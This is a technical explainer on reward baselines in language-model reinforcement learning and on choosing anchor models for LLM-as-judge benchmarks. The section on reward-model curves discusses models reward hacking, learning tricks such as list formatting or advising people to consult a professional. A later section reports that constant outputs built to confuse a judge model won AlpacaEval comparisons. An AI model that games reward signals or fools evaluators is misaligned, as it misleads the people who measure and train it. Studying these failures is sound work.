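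Training without a baseline is riskiest when most rewards are positive. Suppose a developer adds one point for correct formatting, and every answer earns it. Without a baseline, the extra point has the same effect as the baseline of −1 in the two-action experiment, so even wrong answers become more likely when the model samples them. Subtracting the mean reward cancels the extra point.

If the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its choices, falls rapidly during training, the baseline may be too low. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that in a simplified language-model update, a higher baseline always leaves more entropy after the next step. But more entropy isn't always better. In one of the paper's runs, entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80, then stayed high and unstable while accuracy stopped improving. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) likewise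 finds performance is best at an intermediate level of exploration. Entropy is therefore most informative alongside accuracy, and *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends monitoring entropy throughout training.

Trainers should also record the shares of all-right and all-wrong groups separately. A growing share of all-right groups usually means that the model has mastered those problems and needs harder ones. If many groups are all wrong, trainers should use easier problems or sample more answers per problem. If rewards allow partial credit, trainers can check whether the usual group size is too small by sampling 128 answers to a few prompts and looking for sign flips, as Kim did.

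Averages over several runs can hide a bad baseline. In the two-action experiment, most runs succeeded even at the largest step size, and the failures were only obvious in the individual curves. A run that improves and then drops to almost zero reward, as in the auctions, may also indicate a bad baseline. But a step size that is too large can cause the same symptoms. To tell the two apart, a trainer can restart several runs from the same checkpoint and change only the baseline, then repeat the test changing only the step size.

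## Recognising when a training baseline changes the goal

A baseline doesn't affect the average update if the trainer only subtracts it from the reward and samples every answer from the current policy. Many training methods break one of these conditions by rescaling the difference between reward and baseline, training on answers from an older policy, or comparing each answer with a reference answer and applying a nonlinear function to the result. The baseline can then affect which policy training favors.

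### Rescaling the advantage

*Don't Let Gains FADE* puts many recent training methods into one form. For right-or-wrong rewards, the advantage is

c(p) × (r − b),

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, p is the model's solve rate on the problem, and b is the baseline. The factor c(p) sets how much the problem counts. To find c for an unfamiliar method, take a right answer's advantage and subtract a wrong answer's advantage on the same problem.

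In the earlier example, a model got a problem right two times out of eight. Standard GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant, only subtracts the mean. Another method, MaxRL, subtracts the mean and then divides by the mean instead of the standard deviation.

| Method | Right answer's advantage | Wrong answer's advantage | c with 2 of 8 right | c with 4 of 8 right |
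|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | +0.75 | −0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 | 2 |
| MaxRL | +3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

The average update for a problem with solve rate p is c(p) times the gradient of p. If c is the same for every problem, training raises the average solve rate, which is usually what people think they are training for. If c varies with p, training raises the average of another function of p, whose slope is c(p). In very large groups, this function is 2 arcsin(√p) for GRPO and log p for MaxRL.

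Suppose a developer could raise the solve rate from 5% to 10% on one problem, or from 50% to 60% on another. Under Dr. GRPO, the second improvement counts twice as much as the first (0.10 against 0.05). Under GRPO, they count about the same (0.19 for the first and 0.20 for the second), and under MaxRL the first counts nearly four times as much as the second (0.69 against 0.18). A model that solved every problem would score highest under all three. The choice matters because training stops before that point, and because improving on some problems can mean doing less well on others.

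Hard problems also produce few right answers to learn from, so their solve rates have small gradients to begin with. Allowing for this, the weight on a problem is c(p) × p(1 − p). The table gives the weight on a problem with a 5% solve rate as a multiple of the weight on one with a 50% solve rate:

| Method | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
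| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| MaxRL | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.90 |

Small groups often contain no right answer to the harder problem, and a group without one contributes nothing, so MaxRL puts more weight on the harder problem only when groups are fairly large. Changing the group size also changes the goal slightly under GRPO and MaxRL, but not under Dr. GRPO.

### What the weights did in practice

*Don't Let Gains FADE* tests these choices by measuring pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Pass@1 is the ordinary solve rate, while pass@100 depends more on problems the model rarely solves.

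One set of runs trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base to fix software bugs. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the share of tasks that the model failed in all k attempts fell roughly in proportion to k^(-b). The exponent b was 0.39 before training and 0.34 after training with Dr. GRPO, so doubling the number of attempts removed about 24% of the remaining failures before training and 21% after. Dr. GRPO gives the most weight to problems with a 50% solve rate. Most of the training problems were harder than that, so the easier ones improved faster. With MaxRL, b fell only to 0.37.

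A weighting called Power kept it at 0.39. Power multiplies the Dr. GRPO advantage by (1 − p)^(α − 1), where p is the solve rate. This puts the greatest weight on a solve rate of 1/(1 + α), which is one third when α = 2.

The other runs trained two models on competitive programming. These are their scores on LiveCodeBench v6, in percent:

| Training method | Qwen 2.5 7B, pass@1 | Qwen 2.5 7B, pass@100 | CWM 32B, pass@1 | CWM 32B, pass@100 |
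|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.2 | 52.2 | 37.5 | 69.0 |
| No baseline | 29.4 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Dr. GRPO | 37.4 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| Dr. GRPO, failures count double | 35.7 | 60.5 | – | – |
| Power, α = 2 | 40.3 | 66.0 | 61.2 | 82.9 |
| FADE | 40.7 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 85.3 |

For the smaller model, moving the weight toward harder problems improved even pass@1, which Dr. GRPO targets directly. The larger model gained nothing from Power on this benchmark and lost a lot elsewhere. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest that was not part of the training, it scored 41.2% after training with Power and 58.4% after Dr. GRPO. The smaller model did better with Power on the same test, scoring 41.8% compared with 37.9% after Dr. GRPO. So a weighting that suits one model and its training problems can do badly on another model, and it needs testing on tasks outside the training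 set.

### The balance between successes and failures

With fresh answers, changing the baseline b doesn't change the average update, but it changes how much of the update comes from reinforcing right answers and how much from suppressing wrong ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* isolates this balance by dividing the advantages of wrong answers by a constant δ, so δ = 0.5 makes them count double. Entropy collapsed when right answers counted for more than wrong ones, and rose when they counted for less.

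A model writes by choosing one token, or piece of text, at a time. Making one token less likely makes every other token slightly more likely. Tokens that appear in none of the sampled answers therefore become slightly more likely with every failure and slightly less likely with every success. These changes roughly cancel if the group's advantages add up to zero. If failures outweigh successes, all the unused tokens gradually become more likely.

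Each push is tiny because it is proportional to the token's probability. But most trainers use the Adam optimizer, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a tiny push that always points the same way becomes a full-sized step. In unbalanced runs with the 7B model, more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including Thai and Russian tokens, shared the same sign in the main direction of change in the output layer, although the model was learning to write code.

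The paper recommends starting with balanced advantages and adding weight to failures only if entropy collapses. The choice of baseline can unintentionally upset that balance. The median baseline from the previous section is 0 on problems the model usually fails and 1 on problems it usually solves. With right-or-wrong rewards, the model therefore learns only from successes on hard problems and only from failures on easy ones.

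FADE, the method that gives the paper its name, adjusts both c and b during training. It sets Power's α so that problems whose solve rate equals the model's current average get the most weight. At an average of 25%, α is 3. At 50%, α is 1 and the weights are the same as Dr. GRPO's. When entropy falls below a target, FADE lowers δ to a minimum of 0.3, so failures can count up to 3.3 times as much.

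FADE had the highest scores in the table above, but its lead over Dr. GRPO on the 32B model's pass@1 was within the margin of error. On an older version of the benchmark, FADE and Power practically tied for the 7B model. FADE's goal changes as the model improves, so a developer can't describe a FADE run as maximizing any single average. Progress is easier to judge from pass@1 and pass@k on a fixed set of problems than from the training objective.

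### Training on stale answers

Training is often off-policy, because sampling and checking answers can take minutes or hours and trainers want to use each answer more than once. Let μ be the older policy that produced the answers and π the policy in training. Without any correction for the mismatch, the average update is

E_μ[r ∇log π] − b × E_μ[∇log π].

The last average, E_μ[∇log π], is zero when π and μ are the same. When they differ, it is the update that would train π to imitate μ. Lowering the baseline therefore adds some imitation of the old policy μ, and raising it pushes the new policy π away from μ.

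Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, worked out where this update ends up if training continues on the same answers until nothing changes. They assume a policy that can set each answer's probability separately. If the baseline is below μ's average reward, the final probability of answer y is

max(μ(y)(r(y) − b) − τ, 0) ÷ (average reward − b),

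where τ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The final policy's average reward is at least as high as μ's. As the baseline rises, fewer answers survive. Once it reaches the average reward, usually only one does, and the guarantee of improvement no longer holds.

Suppose there are three possible answers, with rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 1, and the old policy gives them 55%, 44% and 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.494.

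| Baseline | Answer worth 0.4 | Answer worth 0.6 | Answer worth 1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55% | 44% | 1% | 0.494 |
| 0 | 44.5% | 53.4% | 2.0% | 0.519 |
| 0.3 | 28.4% | 68.0% | 3.6% | 0.558 |
| 0.45 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.494 (the average) | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

With a baseline of 0.3, every answer has a positive advantage, so τ is zero and each answer's share grows in proportion to its advantage. The best answer reaches 3.6%. With a baseline of 0.45, the average reward after training is higher, but the best answer has disappeared, and later rounds can't bring it back because the policy will never sample it again.

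If the trainer instead keeps the baseline at 0.3 and collects new answers after each round, the best answer's share rises to 10%, 22%, 40% and then 61% in the fifth round. The higher baseline looks better after one round but ends up worse. An even lower baseline is safe but slow, as the row for 0 shows.

With fresh data, the average reward would rise toward 0.6 as the policy changed, and training would gradually stop reinforcing the 0.6 answer. Stale data keeps the average at the old policy's 0.494, so each further pass over the data continues to reinforce that answer.

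### Language models trained on stale answers

Arnal and colleagues tested the idea on language models, sampling eight answers to each mathematics problem from a copy of the model that they updated only every 250 training steps. The baseline was the group's mean reward plus an offset. With an offset of zero, accuracy collapsed in all seven runs of Llama 3.1 8B. An offset of −0.1 made training more stable, while positive offsets caused a collapse sooner. Qwen 2.5 3B followed the same pattern. Among negative offsets, those closer to zero tended to give higher training accuracy, so the best setting was close to the one at which training collapsed.

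Arnal and colleagues suggest an offset of about −0.1, which lowers the baseline. They used rewards of +1 and −1, so with rewards of 1 and 0 the equivalent offset is −0.05. *Don't Let Gains FADE* gives the recommended offset as +0.01 and adds it to the group mean, so anyone who takes the method from that paper will raise the baseline instead. The paper therefore lists the method among those that emphasize failures, although the original version emphasizes successes.

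The two papers also give different advice about balance, perhaps because their data differed in freshness. The FADE runs used answers at most 30 to 48 steps old and limited how far an update could move the policy. Arnal and colleagues used answers up to 250 steps old, with neither a correction nor a limit.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the baseline. They also used rewards of +1 and −1, and observed that on stale data a baseline b has the same effect as changing the mix of right and wrong answers. If a share p of the answers is right, the effective share is

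p(1 − b) ÷ [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(1 + b)].

If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn −1, and 10% of the answers are right, the average reward is −0.8. Using the average reward as the baseline always gives right answers an effective share of 50%. A baseline of 0 gives them 10%, and a baseline of −1 gives them 100%, so wrong answers have no effect.

In one experiment, Llama 3 8B was trained on two sets of 50,000 answers to grade-school math problems, one with 10% right answers and one with 50%. In both cases, accuracy was highest when the effective share of right answers was about 10–20%. Reaching that share takes a baseline well above the average reward, between about −0.38 and 0 for the first set and between 0.6 and 0.8 for the second.

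Their training method treats wrong answers from the old model differently, which probably explains the disagreement. It multiplies the update from each wrong answer by π/μ, capped at 1. If the current model is only a tenth as likely as the old one to give that answer, the update is scaled to a tenth. A wrong answer therefore has little effect once the model has become unlikely to repeat it. Without this correction, training keeps lowering the wrong answer's probability indefinitely, and when Le Roux and colleagues tried that, the model's output was mostly unusable by the end. Training on right answers alone was stable but less accurate than using both.

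Whether to set the baseline above or below the average reward depends on how the method weights old failures. If old failures keep their full weight, the baseline should be somewhat below the average. If their weight fades as the policy changes, a baseline above the average can help the model learn more from its mistakes. A trainer who switches between these methods should retune the baseline.

### A lowered baseline as caution

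Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, ask when training on stale data can have the right goal. At minimum, they require that a model that already has the best policy keep it. They prove that a broad class of updates can meet this requirement in only two ways.

One way is to weight each answer by how much more likely it is under the best policy than under the old one. These weights are very erratic for long answers. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the best policy, the answer gets a weight of about 21,000.

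The other way is to penalize the policy for drifting from a reference model, and to choose the baseline to match. Under such a penalty, the best policy makes better answers more likely until the extra penalty exactly offsets their extra reward. Reward minus penalty is then the same for every answer. If the baseline is the group mean of reward minus penalty, every advantage is zero and the policy stays put, no matter which policy produced the answers. (This doesn't hold for agents whose actions have random results.)

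Lowering that baseline moves the policy slightly away from this ideal point, but Cao and colleagues argue that it helps when data is limited. They show that this amounts to judging each policy by the most pessimistic estimate of rewards that still fits the data, so an answer that appears only a few times can't look good by luck. Their guarantee for the plain group mean requires data that covers every policy the training might consider, whereas with the lowered baseline the result is guaranteed to be nearly as good as any policy that the data covers well.

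Less caution is needed with more data. In their guarantee, the offset is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, so it is a tenth as large with 100 times as many prompts. A fixed offset of −0.1 may therefore be too cautious for a large dataset. This result is theoretical, with no experiments, and it relies on the penalty, which Arnal and colleagues' update doesn't have.

In the three-answer example, caution means staying close to the old policy's proportions. This keeps the answer worth 1 from disappearing, but it also limits that answer to 3.6% after the first round.

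### Comparing each answer with a reference answer

When nobody can check answers automatically, trainers often use a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers that people have compared. The usual kind is built so that the probability of answer y being preferred to answer z is

σ(score of y − score of z), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)).

A trainer can use a reference answer to the same prompt as a baseline and subtract its score from each new answer's score. This doesn't change the goal by itself. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tried it in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* and found no change in performance.

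Putting the difference d through a curve does change the goal, because the reference now determines how much a further improvement is worth. Wang and colleagues use log σ(d), the logarithm of the modeled chance of beating the reference. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use σ(d), the chance itself, which amounts to training for the win rate that the reward model predicts. The slopes of the curves give the value of one more point of score, for small improvements:

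| Answer's score compared with the reference | Plain difference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points below | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Level | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 points above | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid both flatten out above the reference, so the model gains little by pushing a good answer's score higher. But the log-sigmoid puts most of its pressure on poor answers, while the sigmoid puts almost none on answers far below the reference.

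The curves can therefore rank policies differently. Suppose one policy's answers always have a 50% chance of beating the reference, while another's have a 95% chance half the time and a 10% chance the other half. The second policy scores higher under the sigmoid because its average chance of winning is 52.5%. The first scores higher under the log-sigmoid, with an average of −0.69 against −1.18, because the 10% answers sharply lower the second policy's average.

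Changing the reference can also reverse which policy is preferred. If the reference scores three points lower, the steady policy wins 95% of the time and the uneven one 84%. If it scores three points higher, the uneven policy wins 25% of the time and the steady one 5%. As with the win rates discussed earlier, risk-taking is rewarded when the reference is strong and penalised when it is weak.

Wang and colleagues recommend a reference that is good but within the model's reach. For helpfulness training, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that". If the reference is too low, the reward flattens while answers are still poor. If it is too high, the log-sigmoid is nearly a straight line and has no effect. Using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than the raw score, partly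 because adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt leaves this kind of reward model's predictions unchanged.

The log-sigmoid also makes it sensible to add up scores for different qualities. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the first answer does better with the log-sigmoid. This is because, if the two judgments are independent, the log-sigmoid scores add up to the logarithm of the chance of beating the reference on both qualities. That chance is 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second.

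### Whether the curve limits reward hacking

Reward hacking in this setting means finding answers that score well with the reward model without being better. The argument for passing scores through a curve such as the log-sigmoid is that a reward model is least reliable at very high scores, where it has seen few examples. Wang and colleagues give the example of two answers with 99% and 99.9% chances of beating the reference. Training on raw scores with a typical drift penalty raises the probability of the second answer relative to the first by a factor of about 10, compared with 1.01 when the log-sigmoid is used.

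In their tests, the log-sigmoid curve did limit hacking. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and had other models judge the answers. Training with the log-sigmoid produced a higher win rate than training with raw scores at every distance from the starting model. It also reduced two tricks that raised reward-model scores, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

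Fu and colleagues got a less favorable result for the log-sigmoid. They trained Gemma 2 2B with several kinds of reward, then had another model compare each trained version's answers with the starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers. MT-Bench is a separate test of conversation, scored out of 10.

| Training reward | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
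|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on raw scores ruined the model. The log-sigmoid prevented most of the damage, but the win rate still fell during training while the reward model's score kept rising. The sigmoid gave the best results on both tests. The log-sigmoid may have done worse than the sigmoid because it has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can still produce a huge negative reward. Fu and colleagues argue that such large rewards destabilize the value function their main training method relies on.

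The reference answer explains only part of the improvement. Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores uses no reference, yet it performed close to the sigmoid, and capping the reward also reduced hacking. Centering on the reference did help, since curves applied to the difference from a reference consistently beat the same kinds of curve applied to the raw score. The curve's position also matters. With a steeper sigmoid moved three points to the right, the model learned slowly at first and began hacking later in training.

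Passing the score through a curve such as a sigmoid doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and near the reference the curve is still steep enough for scoring errors to change the reward substantially. If a trick raises an answer's score from level with the reference to three points above it, the reward rises from 0.50 to 0.95, so training would still strongly reinforce the trick. Trainers should therefore check samples with a judge that wasn't used in training, even if the reward has leveled off.

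The rest of the training method can also undo the flattening. Suppose a group has two answers, three and four points above the reference. Their sigmoid rewards are 0.953 and 0.982, so subtracting the mean leaves advantages of only about ±0.015. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns them into −1 and +1, just as it would if the answers were far apart. Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid helped less under GRPO. They attribute this to GRPO having no value function to destabilize, but the division may contribute. A trainer who wants to keep the flattening can use Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

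Some trainers may prefer to have a judge compare each answer with a reference answer and give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The solve rate p is then the model's win rate on each prompt, and the weights from the start of this section apply. With the group mean as the baseline, a prompt on which the model beats the reference 95% of the time gets 0.19 times the weight of one on which they are evenly matched. The choice of reference answers therefore also determines which prompts the model learns most from. As the model improves, prompts with weak references stop contributing to training, and the trainer has to replace those references with stronger ones for the model to keep learning from those prompts.

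## Choosing the reference model in pairwise evaluation

Comparisons with a reference answer are also a common way to rank finished models on prompts with no single right answer, such as a request for a short story. The judge is usually another language model, because human experts are slow and expensive.

The number of comparisons grows quickly when every pair of models is compared. M models form M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so 22 models form 231 pairs, which takes 173,250 comparisons on 750 prompts. A 23rd model would add 16,500 more. Many benchmarks therefore compare every model with a single reference model, the anchor, and rank the models by their win rates against it. If the anchor is one of the 22 models, this takes 15,750 comparisons, plus 750 for each new model.

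AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard are popular benchmarks that compare models with a reference model. The first version of AlpacaEval used an early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as its reference. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons with that model, so even a far better model could score at most 4.7 points higher than GPT-4. For version 2.0, the AlpacaEval leaderboard lists a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023 as both the reference and the judge.

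Arena-Hard originally had 500 prompts and used GPT-4-0314 as its baseline, which Arena, the benchmark's developer, called a "strong baseline model". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a data page, lists 72 models scored against GPT-4-0314, with o1-mini highest at 0.79 out of 1. The EvalScope toolkit still uses this baseline by default for the original benchmark. Arena-Hard v2.0 has 750 prompts, and NVIDIA's NeMo Skills toolkit sets it up with a newer baseline, o3-mini.

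### Strong, weak and mid-ranked anchors

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the choice of anchor matters. Five judges compared every pair of 22 models on Arena-Hard v2.0, 866,250 comparisons in total, which gave an all-pairs ranking for each judge. The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor and compared the resulting ranking with the all-pairs one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

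These are the results for four of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Anchor | τ with the all-pairs ranking | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 231 | τ with a human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (mid-ranked) | 0.957 | 5 | 0.514 |
| o3-mini | 0.948 | 6 | 0.486 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (weak) | 0.827 | 20 | 0.448 |
| o3 (the strongest) | 0.818 | 21 | 0.324 |

Using the strongest model as the anchor put four times as many pairs in the wrong order as using a mid-ranked one. A randomly chosen anchor gave an average Kendall's τ of 0.92, so picking at random would have been better than picking the strongest model. That model, o3, was the worst anchor for all five judges. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, using o3 as the anchor gave a τ of only 0.662, with 39 pairs in the wrong order.

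The evidence on weak anchors is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick was a better-than-average anchor for two of the five judges. But when Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, the old and weak Falcon 40B was by far the worst anchor. Using it put 11 of the 55 model pairs in the wrong order, compared with one for each of the two best anchors.

A good anchor reproduces the judge's ranking, which may differ from the public's. The human ranking in the table comes from votes on Arena's public leaderboard. Even DeepSeek-V3's all-pairs ranking had a τ of only 0.495 with it, so the two disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Some anchors matched the human ranking better, with a τ of up to 0.581, though the highest of 22 results is probably partly due to luck. Switching judges changed the all-pairs agreement with people by up to 0.18, while switching anchors changed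 agreement by roughly 0.2 to 0.3, depending on the judge. Benchmark designers should therefore choose the anchor as carefully as the judge.

### Informative comparisons

o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. If o3 beats two models on a prompt, that prompt gives little evidence of which of the two is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the anchor.

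Suppose the judge records only wins and losses, and a share q of the models beat the anchor on some prompt. Two models picked at random then get different verdicts with a probability of about

2q(1 − q).

A prompt is informative for comparing two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. If the only verdicts are win and loss, the chance that two models differ is 50% when half the models beat the anchor and 18% when only a tenth do. The judges in the study could also distinguish clear wins and losses from slight ones, which made more prompts informative. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share among the 22 anchors.

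The share of informative prompts determines how large a benchmark has to be. Suppose the better of two models gets the better verdict on 55% of informative prompts, an edge of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of informative prompts must be

[(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 617.

Reliably separating two models this close takes about 1,012 prompts (617 ÷ 0.61) with o3-mini as the anchor and about 1,372 with o3. The benchmark has 750, so it can't do this with either anchor. For an edge of 10 points, 251 prompts are enough with o3-mini and 341 with o3.

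With 750 prompts, a test can reliably detect an edge of about 5.8 points when the anchor is o3-mini and 6.8 points when it is o3. Choosing o3 reduces precision about as much as discarding a quarter of the prompts. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs fewer prompts because it also uses the size of each win. For an anchor with an average share of informative prompts, it reduces the number needed to detect a 5-point edge from 1,143 to 930, which is still more than 750.

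Across the 22 anchors, the share of informative prompts accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well each anchor reproduced the all-pairs ranking. Adding prompts helped most anchors. With about 600 prompts, the average anchor agreed with the human ranking nearly as well as the all-pairs comparison did, but o3 remained far behind even with 750.

A small pilot can rule out bad anchors before the full evaluation. Using ten prompts and at least three models to compare, Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated each anchor's informative share, and their estimates had a correlation above 0.86 with the full results. The strongest and weakest models consistently ranked among the three least informative anchors.

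### Rankings that change with the anchor

Two models can swap places when the anchor changes, even if the judge is perfectly consistent and the anchors are equally strong. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half about writing, and the judge always picks the answer with the higher quality:

| | Coding quality | Writing quality | Win rate against P | Win rate against Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
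| Model A | 8 | 4 | **100%** | 50% |
| Model B | 5 | 7 | 50% | **100%** |
| Anchor P | 6 | 3 | – | 50% |
| Anchor Q | 4 | 5 | 50% | – |

Models A and B each win half of their comparisons with each other, as do the anchors P and Q. But P is so weak at writing that comparing A with it hides A's weakness at writing, and Q is so weak at coding that it hides B's weakness at coding. Averaging the win rates against both anchors gives A and B 75% each, so they tie, as they do when compared directly.

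An inconsistent judge can also cause two models to swap places in the ranking. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With C as the anchor, B wins and A loses, even though the judge prefers A to B when comparing them directly. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such patterns on AlpacaEval. Across four sets of three models, GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23%.

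Most of these cases involved ties rather than full circles. Xu and colleagues treated nearly even preferences as ties, and also counted cases such as A beating B and B beating C while A only tied with C. Without the tie category, the rates were below 3% for both judges. When the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, no circles remained among the 20 models. One circle appeared when they used a single verdict per pair, with the answers in random order, instead of averaging over both orders.

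Changing the anchor, the model that the others are compared with, changed the rankings. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, using each model as the anchor once, and only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking. This is a strict test, since two neighbors swapping places changes both their ranks. When the judge compared GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o directly, they tied, but GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68%.

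Their remedy is to compare every pair of models and fit the results with the Bradley-Terry model, which scores models with the same formula that reward models use to score answers. On AlpacaEval, after adjusting for answer length, this raised τ with the human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, reducing the number of pairs in the wrong order from 17 to 13 out of 190. The improvement comes from the extra comparisons, because with just one anchor the Bradley-Terry model ranks the other models in the same order as their win rates.

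Xu and colleagues also propose SWIM, a tournament that needs fewer comparisons. It compares each new model first with a random opponent, then repeatedly with the remaining opponent whose current rating is closest to the new model's. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the all-pairs rankings did.

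Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that an inconsistent judge can still produce a good ranking, because most inconsistencies involve items of nearly equal quality. They had six small models rank school texts and student essays that people had already rated. On the school texts, Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict only 22% of the time when the two texts switched positions, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings correlated about equally well with the human ranking, at 0.68 and 0.69. None of the judges' preferences formed a full circle, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. However, the tests did not involve leaderboards, where readers often care most about the order of nearly equal models.

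### Constant answers that beat the anchor

Even a well-chosen reference model doesn't protect a benchmark if an entrant can confuse the judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "models" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. Answers that just praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0. But a text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing won 86.5% after length adjustment, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. The adjustment helped this short answer, which won 76.9% without it. The same text also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard.

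According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's glossary page, the entry still has the highest score on AlpacaEval but is labeled "adversarial". The leaderboard also separates community submissions from results verified by its maintainers, as it did before the attack. These labels help readers ignore a known cheat, but they wouldn't expose a subtler one. Operators can check a new judge by entering constant answers themselves, including known attacks, and confirming that these answers score close to zero.

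### When the baseline is a pool of opponents

Arena's public leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena, has no fixed reference model. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes. The baseline is the whole pool of opponents, which changes as models are added, so a model can drop in rank without getting any worse. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists five models added to the text leaderboard between October 1 and October 26, 2026.

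A developer can exploit the noise in these scores by entering several versions of a model and keeping the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies tested many versions privately before publishing one. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. To show the effect, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which made the model and competes on the leaderboard.)

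Arena replied that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagree about how much selection can add. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation for identical versions supports the smaller estimate. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores is too high by about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points.

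However, 11 points can matter when the competition is close. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 56 points, or about 3 points per place, so a gain of 11 points could move a model up nearly four places.

If the versions really differ, some of the gain from selection is real. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, and Arena argues that helping developers find their best version is good. Only the part of the score that comes from luck is bias. Collecting new votes on the chosen version shows how large that part was, because those votes weren't used to choose it.

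Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test several versions of a model privately. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release. If the earlier votes still count toward the final score, this reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

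The policy also requires developers who receive a score before release to confirm that they will release the same model. Arena had complained in April 2025 that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Removing opponents also changes the baseline. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score depends on votes against the opponents it faced while active, so it may not predict well how the model would do against newer ones. Arena now publishes a list of retired models.

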